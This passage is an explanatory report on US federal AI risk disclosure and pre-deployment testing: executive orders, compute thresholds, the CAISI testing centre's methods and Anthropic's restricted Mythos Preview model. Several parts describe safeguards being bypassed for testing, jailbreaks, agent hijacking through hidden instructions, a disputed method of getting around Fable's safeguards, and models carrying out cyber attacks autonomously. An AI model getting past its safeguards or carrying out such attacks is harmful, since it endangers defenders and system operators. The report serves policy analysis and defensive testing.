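# Federal AI risk disclosure and pre-deployment testing in the United States

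## What testing and disclosure mean, and what federal law requires

Pre-deployment testing examines an AI model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards before the developer releases it to customers or the public. Risk disclosure means telling the government, the public or people who defend computer systems what a model can do or has done. Both matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

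Federal government testing of AI models in the United States is voluntary, and developers have no general federal duty to disclose the results of their own tests. Some developers let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre (founded as the US AI Safety Institute), examine new models by agreement. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June, called for a further voluntary framework giving agencies up to 30 days' early access to certain models. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the accord consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry.

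### Tests, audits and approval

People use the word "testing" for several arrangements that differ in who does the checking and whether anyone can stop a release.

Developers test their own models. They choose the tests, see the results first and, unless a law requires otherwise, decide who else sees them. Much of this testing is red-teaming, which the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, most often by a dedicated team that acts like an adversary.

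In an external audit, an outside private body assesses the company's models or safety controls. The auditor is somewhat independent of the company but depends on it for access unless a law guarantees that access.

In a government test, public officials or their laboratories examine the model. They can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyber attacks that private auditors may lack. In November 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

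Preclearance, also called licensing, is a rule that a model may not be released until an authority approves it. Without preclearance, a government can still test a model and tell the developer what it found, but it has no say over the release date. Executive Order 14409 takes this approach and disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Gottheimer's bill, one of several pending in Congress, would come much closer to preclearance, because release would generally depend on the developer following the government's recommendations.

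Disclosure has three possible audiences, and they need different things. Government officials need to know about dangerous capabilities early enough to prepare for them, and they can receive the information in confidence. Defenders, such as software maintainers, hospitals, banks and utilities, need details of particular weaknesses, or access to the model, in time to make repairs. The public needs enough to judge a product and the company behind it, though a full account of a working attack would also help attackers. A company can inform one audience fully without informing the others. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier agreements gave federal testers access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI without providing for public transparency about the testing.

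### Training compute as a threshold

Any reporting or testing law has to specify which models it covers. A common measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed over a model's whole training run, regardless of how fast the computers are. Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10^26 operations.

The method of counting can decide whether a model falls above or below the line. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department counted one "multiply-accumulate" (multiply two numbers, then add a third) as two operations. Training consists mostly of such steps. Engineers often estimate the total for a standard model at six operations per parameter per token, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training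 text would therefore need about

6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 operations,

which puts it just over the line. If each multiply-accumulate counted once, the same run would come to roughly half that and escape.

The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of more than 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so they would take longer.

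A company can estimate compute before training starts, so officials can learn about a model months before anyone can test it. But compute measures the effort that goes into a model rather than the danger the law is meant to address. Executive Order 14110 defined the models it targeted, "dual-use foundation models", largely by capability. These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyber attacks, or evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if the finished product had safeguards. The compute threshold was a stand-in until the Commerce Department settled on better technical conditions, and the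 order set a threshold a thousand times lower (10^23) for models trained primarily on biological sequence data.

In September 2024 the department judged that the main threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and that between zero and 15 companies passed the thresholds for models and clusters. A fixed threshold becomes less selective as computing gets cheaper and more models pass it, and more efficient training can leave a dangerous model below it. Executive Order 14409 uses a classified benchmark of cyber capability instead of compute.

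### From the 2023 commitments to the 2025 repeal

In July 2023 seven leading AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would test their systems internally and externally before release, with independent experts doing some of the testing. The White House's announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, also said that an executive order was coming and that the administration would pursue bipartisan legislation. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that an accompanying document limited the commitments to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded models already on the market.

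The executive order followed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The reports had to cover:

- training activities, current and planned, and the security measures protecting them
- who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained model), and how the company protected them
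- the results of red-team tests, with any steps the company had taken to meet safety objectives.

The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's standards agency, to write guidance for those tests. Until NIST did so, companies had to hand over the results of any red-teaming they had conducted on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and on self-replication. During that period, a company that had run no such tests had no results to send. Section 4.2 imposed a duty to disclose but gave officials no access to the models themselves and no power to delay a release.

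On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. A rule it proposed that September would have made the survey recurring. Any company planning a training run above 10^26 operations within six months would have had to email a notice each quarter to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control arm. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven more for any clarification. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. The answers would have been confidential by statute, so the rule would have served only the government, not the other two audiences.

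The department had not issued a final rule when Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. That day, he rescinded Biden's order through Executive Order 14148. Executive Order 14179, issued three days later, directed agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Rescinding Biden's order ended the instruction to collect reports and the compute thresholds that triggered them, and removed the basis for the unfinished rule. Congress had never put the reporting duty into a statute, so no reporting obligation remained.

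### The dispute over the repeal

The administration's stated reason, in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), was that the Biden order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The word "foreshadowed" is fair, because the reporting itself was light. The Commerce Department estimated that its proposed survey would take all new respondents combined 5,000 hours a year, about what two or three full-time employees work, and described the companies affected as "well-resourced".

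Critics worried more about what the reports would lead to. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, argued that the information seemed better suited to designing future regulation than to supporting defence production. Mehra expected disclosure to require specialised staff and delay products, but gave no figures for either. The brief also warned of regulatory capture, because agencies that know little about AI may rely on the dominant companies for expertise and end up with rules that start-ups cannot afford to follow. Mehra further argued that compute thresholds and disclosure mandates slow American developers in a technology race with China, and so weaken the defence they are meant to support.

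Supporters of a mandate started from the fact that a developer knows far more about its newest model than anyone else does. In 2024 the Commerce Department argued that the government needed test results to prepare for foreign adversaries or non-state groups using such models to build weapons, and to judge whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military use. Advocates now make a similar case against letting developers police themselves. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP in December 2026 that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful, partly because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that voluntary schemes have gaps if major developers decline to join.

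The Biden order would have only partly addressed these worries, because officials would have learned what companies had found but had no independent way to check whether the companies had tested thoroughly enough. The industry is also not united now in support of the repeal. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that OpenAI asked Congress in September 2026 for mandatory national rules, including testing protocols, independent assessment and incident reporting.

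### What a president can order without Congress

A president can direct federal agencies and invite companies to cooperate, but needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to compel a private company. Congress has passed no statute on the release of AI models, so both administrations relied on older laws.

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute best known for letting the government prioritise defence orders and pay to expand production. The Act also lets the president require reports and inspect records and property as "necessary or appropriate" to administer it, and gather information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Commerce Department presented its survey as one of these studies. It reasoned that military equipment, signals intelligence and cybersecurity products increasingly contain AI, so the government had to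 know who was building the most capable models and how safe they were.

Mehra objects that the information power exists only to serve the Act's purposes, and that presidents have historically used the Act to secure tangible goods in a crisis. AI was not in short supply. Mehra also thought courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find powers of vast economic or political significance in a broadly worded statute.

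The objection is stronger against the order as a whole than against its reporting section. The passages Mehra quotes on discrimination, content labelling and displaced workers come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. Section 4.2, the reporting section, cites national defence and critical infrastructure, and most of its interim list of tests concerns recognisable security threats. Mehra also accepts that courts would probably let a president require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, provided the order had a concrete link to defence needs. The order was repealed before any court ruled on the question.

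Even read broadly, the Defense Production Act's information power lets officials require reports and conduct inspections, but not forbid a release. The power is also temporary, so a disclosure duty built on it would need Congress to keep renewing it. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* gave 30 September 2026 as the next expiry date for most of the Act's authorities. The few permanent sections listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) do not include the power to require reports.

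On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, his administration turned to export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the dispute behind the letter as one over a method of getting around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the result a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up a handful of minor vulnerabilities, and that other public models had the same problem.

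Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions the letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department tell a company by letter that it needs a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using these grounds to impose a worldwide licence requirement on every foreign person.

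A more basic doubt is whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export at all. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to cover remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not. The government would probably reply that foreign laboratories can question a model extensively and train a copy on its answers, a technique called distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, rejects that argument because the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner compiled software as a "deemed export", even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay considers the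 president's emergency economic powers an even weaker basis for control, partly because the statute that grants them protects "informational materials".

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 requirement, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. During the same weeks, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

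The executive branch took a released model off the market for eighteen days, on contested legal grounds, though it had no settled right to test the model before its release. The disclaimer in Executive Order 14409 did not prevent this, because it covers only the order's own section on frontier models, and another clause preserves whatever authority agencies hold under other laws. Rozenshtein found the legal theory partly plausible but concluded that Congress should set the standards and procedure if the federal government intends to switch frontier models on and off.

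### Why Congress has not filled the gap

Mehra counted more than 120 AI bills in Congress by January 2025. Only a handful had become law, mostly as parts of larger packages such as the annual defence bill, and those did more to promote research than to restrict anyone. AP reported that the Republicans who controlled both chambers in 2025 and 2026 concentrated on supporting innovation. Lawmakers still disagree about whether a federal law should displace state laws on AI, which is known as preemption.

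Concern about China has slowed even voluntary measures. Trump withdrew an earlier draft of the June 2026 order on 21 May, reportedly because it might hinder American companies competing with Chinese models. That draft would have asked developers for up to 90 days' access before release, and the signed version cut this to 30, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The concern is a strong argument against a long waiting period, since a rival can release a model in the meantime, but a much weaker one against a quarterly report, which need not delay a release.

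Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, while Trump remains president. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for legislation on frontier-model safety and finds some Republican support for it, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

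## The Commerce Department's testing centre and its voluntary agreements

CAISI, the main federal body that tests AI models before release, is a small group of scientists and engineers within NIST.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* traces the centre to President Biden's 2023 executive order. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in November 2024 it founded an international network of government bodies that study how to measure AI systems. The network's members include Britain, France, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*.

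The institute survived the repeal of Biden's order. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: spreading AI through the US economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. The list has no separate area for dangerous capabilities, though testing for them fits under secure deployment.

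By early November 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September 2026, also uses it.

### The agreements with five companies

The centre announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding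 (written statements of what each side intends to do).

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements let officials evaluate a model before the public can use it, assess it again after release and do research with the developer. It mentions no minimum period of access and no consequence if a test reveals a danger. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre.

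Developers have reasons to take part voluntarily. Testers who can draw on government expertise examine their models, and developers can fix the problems they find. In June 2026 OpenAI called for CAISI to have more money and responsibilities, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. Self-interest may have played a part, since analysts told the Journal that companies might worry about security officials judging a model risky and slowing its release. OpenAI probably preferred a civilian testing office it already worked with.

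NIST said in the May announcement that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The figure appears to include assessments made after release, so it does not mean that the centre tested 40 models before release.

Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that within a week the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. The department gave no explanation at the time. People familiar with the matter later told the Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed the executive order on frontier models. The agreements seem to have survived, since Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* still described the centre in July as working with all five companies.

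### How a test works

To start a test under the agreements, the developer gives the centre access to the model, often in a version with reduced or no safeguards. Commercial models normally refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters may block the requests or the answers. If a tester asks for help with an attack and the model refuses, the tester learns that the safeguards worked on that request but not whether the model could have carried out the attack. The model's ability matters because an attacker may find a prompt that gets past the safeguards (a "jailbreak") or steal the model's weights and remove the safeguards.

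Testers remove a model's safeguards as part of elicitation, the attempt to find the most a model can do. The resulting scores can overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the released product. Testers therefore have to test the safeguards separately, by sending sensitive requests to a protected version and trying to get past the safeguards.

The centre concentrates on what its website calls "demonstrable risks". According to Reuters, its staff want to limit American adversaries' chances of using AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, or to corrupt the data used to train American models. The third main concern is cyber attack, which the centre's recent reports cover in the most detail. In a cyber test, the model works as an agent, receiving tools and a target and then choosing its own steps. Biological risks are harder to test this directly. One published measure is the share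 of sensitive biology questions that a model's safeguards block.

Some of this work needs knowledge that a standards agency does not have, so CAISI convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. Its members regularly give feedback, and evaluators from across government may join the tests. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, so that an expert can compare a model's answer with secret information without exposing that information to the developer's other staff or the public.

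To make results comparable, the testers give each model the same tasks and limit how much text it may process. They may also repeat a task, because a model that fails once can succeed on another try. The centre then combines scores from many tasks using a method inspired by item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for examinations. This approach estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability at the same time, so solving a hard task counts for more than solving an easy one.

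On the centre's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, and a lead of *d* points multiplies them by 10^(*d*/400). If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a success rate of about 91%, and one 800 points higher has odds of 100 to 1, or about 99%. Near the top of the scale, a large gap in points can therefore correspond to a small gap in success rates.

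CAISI's findings go to the developer, which can change the model or its safeguards, and to government agencies, which can prepare for what the model can do. The findings need not be published. Transformer noticed that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI, the British testing institute, and none found by CAISI. AISI's testers may be more productive, but CAISI's findings may also have stayed confidential, so the documents are weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work.

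### Two evaluations of Chinese models

The centre's July 2026 reports on two Chinese models show its methods in more detail. CAISI tested both models after their release and had no agreement with either company.

The first model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

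The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 would help develop cyber attacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. But it appeared to resist jailbreaks and agent hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Resistance to these attacks offers less protection in an open-weight model because, as NIST cautioned, people who run the model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards altogether.

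CAISI carried out the second evaluation, of Kimi K3, jointly with AISI. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, so defenders could learn roughly what to expect before anyone could download the model.

One part of the evaluation used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a real flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Early steps include reaching the flawed code and causing a crash. Later steps include reading and changing the program's memory at will and controlling what it executes next. The last step is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run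 any program on the target.

The other part was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 made ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. The table gives the average results. The ExploitBench average for the leading American models comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

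| Model | ExploitBench score | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 |
| Leading US models | 76% | 28.5 |

The testers had switched off the outer safeguards of the American models, so the comparison measures what the models can do rather than what the public versions allow. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The clearest difference was at the highest level of ExploitBench, arbitrary code execution. Kimi K3 achieved it in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average. But all of the tasks involve one piece of software, and Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited the testers to some of their usual cyber tests. NIST therefore gave its estimate of the model's overall cyber ability a wider margin of error than its estimates for the other models.

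On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two best models tested earlier. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. By a standard calculation, one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. The one success does show that the model can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself once it has a foothold. The simulation was easier than many real targets because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route to the goal.

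### When the public reports stopped

Press accounts differ on when the centre stopped publishing, with the earliest date being June 2026. In the week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, people familiar with the matter told the Journal that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had instructed CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented the order. CAISI continued testing internally. Transformer also places the halt in June.

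But the GLM-5.2 report came out on 17 July and the Kimi K3 report on 23 July, and NIST updated the Kimi K3 report on 12 August. The June instruction therefore either allowed exceptions or did not hold for long. Both reports served the centre's task of tracking competition with China, which may explain why they were published.

The first instruction to stop publishing came in June. Congress began asking questions in August, according to the Associated Press. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, objected that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). He did not complain of a halt to all reports, and he cited the July evaluation of Kimi K3. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing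 its research, but did not say when the final halt came.

Despite the halt, officials and the developer of a tested model can still receive CAISI's results. Outside researchers and most defenders lose a source of measurements that does not depend on the companies' own accounts. The public can no longer check whether the centre is doing its job, which matters more because no law defines that job.

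### A small budget and no permanent director

The administration sets CAISI's duties. No statute defines them, though several bills in Congress would. A president or commerce secretary can therefore change or end those duties without asking Congress.

The centre has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, according to the Associated Press. Transformer puts the figure at about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that is spread over two years. On that count, AISI has almost six times as much money, as well as more than three times the staff. The two comparisons imply similar budgets for AISI, roughly $80 million to $90 million.

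Some officials and lawmakers in Trump's own party accept that the centre needs more resources. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to establish the centre in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year.

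The centre has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days in April 2026. The White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for the company, according to Washington Post reporting cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over and left in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave Reuters no reason, but a department official indicated that everyone had understood the appointment to be interim from the start, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). If so, Fall's departure is weaker evidence of turmoil than Burns's. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and was already assessing candidates for the permanent post, which was still empty in November.

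Technical skill seems to be less of a problem for the centre than its lack of influence. Transformer described the staff as among the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the June export-control letter took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Yet the tests seem to have had little effect on the outcome, which Transformer attributes to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. It is unclear from that account what the tests found, and therefore whether officials disregarded a warning or a reassurance.

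### Reporting to the White House

In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will politicise decisions about cyber attacks and biological weapons, and that the White House will soften or suppress findings that trouble the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects more broadly to treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. In Toh's view, this approach neglects risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

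Others argue that being closer to Trump could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June give this view some support, because security officials were gaining control of model evaluation. Executive Order 14409 relied on a classified benchmark from the National Security Agency, and a national security memorandum discussed AI threats without including CAISI. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing. Even a fully independent testing office makes no difference if nobody consults it. Britain offers a partial precedent for closeness, since AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

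During 2026 the White House removed one of the centre's directors and had an announcement of its agreements taken down, and administration officials told the centre to stop publishing. These actions show that the White House was willing to control the centre's staff and public statements, though not that anyone altered a test result. Any increase in the centre's funding would need the agreement of Congress, which sets its annual appropriation. CAISI's new reporting line is informal, so it does not guarantee the centre a role in the next decision about a dangerous model.

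## Claude Mythos Preview and the private decision about whom to warn

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the public because it was too good at breaking into software. No federal rule specified who should hear about the model first. Anthropic chose which organisations to warn and equip, and added more in June, after the White House had objected to an earlier plan to expand the list.

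### What Anthropic found

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and its hacking ability comes from its skill at writing and reasoning about code. In a few weeks, Anthropic used it to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's own developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in firewalls, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic reported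 that the model did nearly all of this without human steering.

An attacker has to find a weakness and then build an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of it. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on both skills in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch replied that some of those comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that others relied on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

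Epoch was less sure about the gain in finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the extra spending may explain much of the rise. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already scanned their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and ranking the real flaws better.

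The model's much greater ability to exploit vulnerabilities is a good reason to keep it from the public. Its advantage in finding them is less certain, so those left off Anthropic's list may be less disadvantaged. They could search their own software with older public models, though they would have more false alarms to sort through.

### How Anthropic chose its partners

In its technical report on the model, Anthropic said it held the model back because of the "large increase in capabilities". The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous models, did not require this. Anthropic had no safeguards it considered strong enough for a general release, and it wanted defenders to use the time before rivals caught up. In April it thought other developers might release similar models within about 18 months. By June it expected many of them to have such models within six to 12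 months.

The programme, Project Glasswing, began with 11 named partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Many partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

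Starting with the makers of widely used software makes sense because when Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, every hospital and water company that installs the update benefits, even if it has never used Mythos Preview. JPMorganChase's place on the list is harder to justify to other banks, since a bank that scans its own network mainly protects itself and its customers.

In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give roughly 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to about 120. An administration official cited security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional parties with the government, as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*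 (2026) reported.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, after what it called close collaboration with the government and others. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that power, water, healthcare and communications had not been well represented in the first group. It said partners were selected because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and for most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Keeping the group small had not guaranteed secrecy, as the company was already investigating a report in April that unauthorised users had gained access to a version of the model.

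### When governments heard

Anthropic briefed senior US officials before the launch, a company official told Bloomberg (*White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*, Miami Herald). The briefings included staff of CAISI and of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps operators of banks, power plants and other essential services defend themselves. On launch day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to a meeting in Washington and urged them to use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems, which banks without access could do only if Anthropic granted it.

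CISA had been briefed on Mythos Preview but still could not use it on 21 April, by which time the National Security Agency was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that CISA got full access only in June, about two months after the launch, and that a US official said the White House had still not set clear parameters for using the model. Infrastructure operators often look to CISA for guidance on which threats to deal with first, so its delay mattered more than most.

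Losing more than a third of its staff may have slowed CISA down, and so may the government's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in March the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, used Mythos Preview despite both steps.

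California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, issued a public bulletin on 28 April, three weeks after the announcement. The bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), gave the launch date as 14 April, a week after the actual date.

Abroad, only Britain had access at first, and AISI soon published its own tests of the model. The European Commission had met Anthropic at least three times by late April, but they had not agreed on how to share the model, according to *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Miami Herald. The head of Germany's cybersecurity agency met Anthropic employees in San Francisco and learned something about how the model worked, but her agency could not test it. Of the eight national cyber agencies in Europe that Politico asked, only Germany's confirmed that it had opened talks, The Decoder noted.

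Japan gained access in June, but its government did not say whether any company outside finance was included, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence*. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at about the same time. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA began testing around September, after months of further negotiation, and that Anthropic had already superseded the version it tested.

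### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

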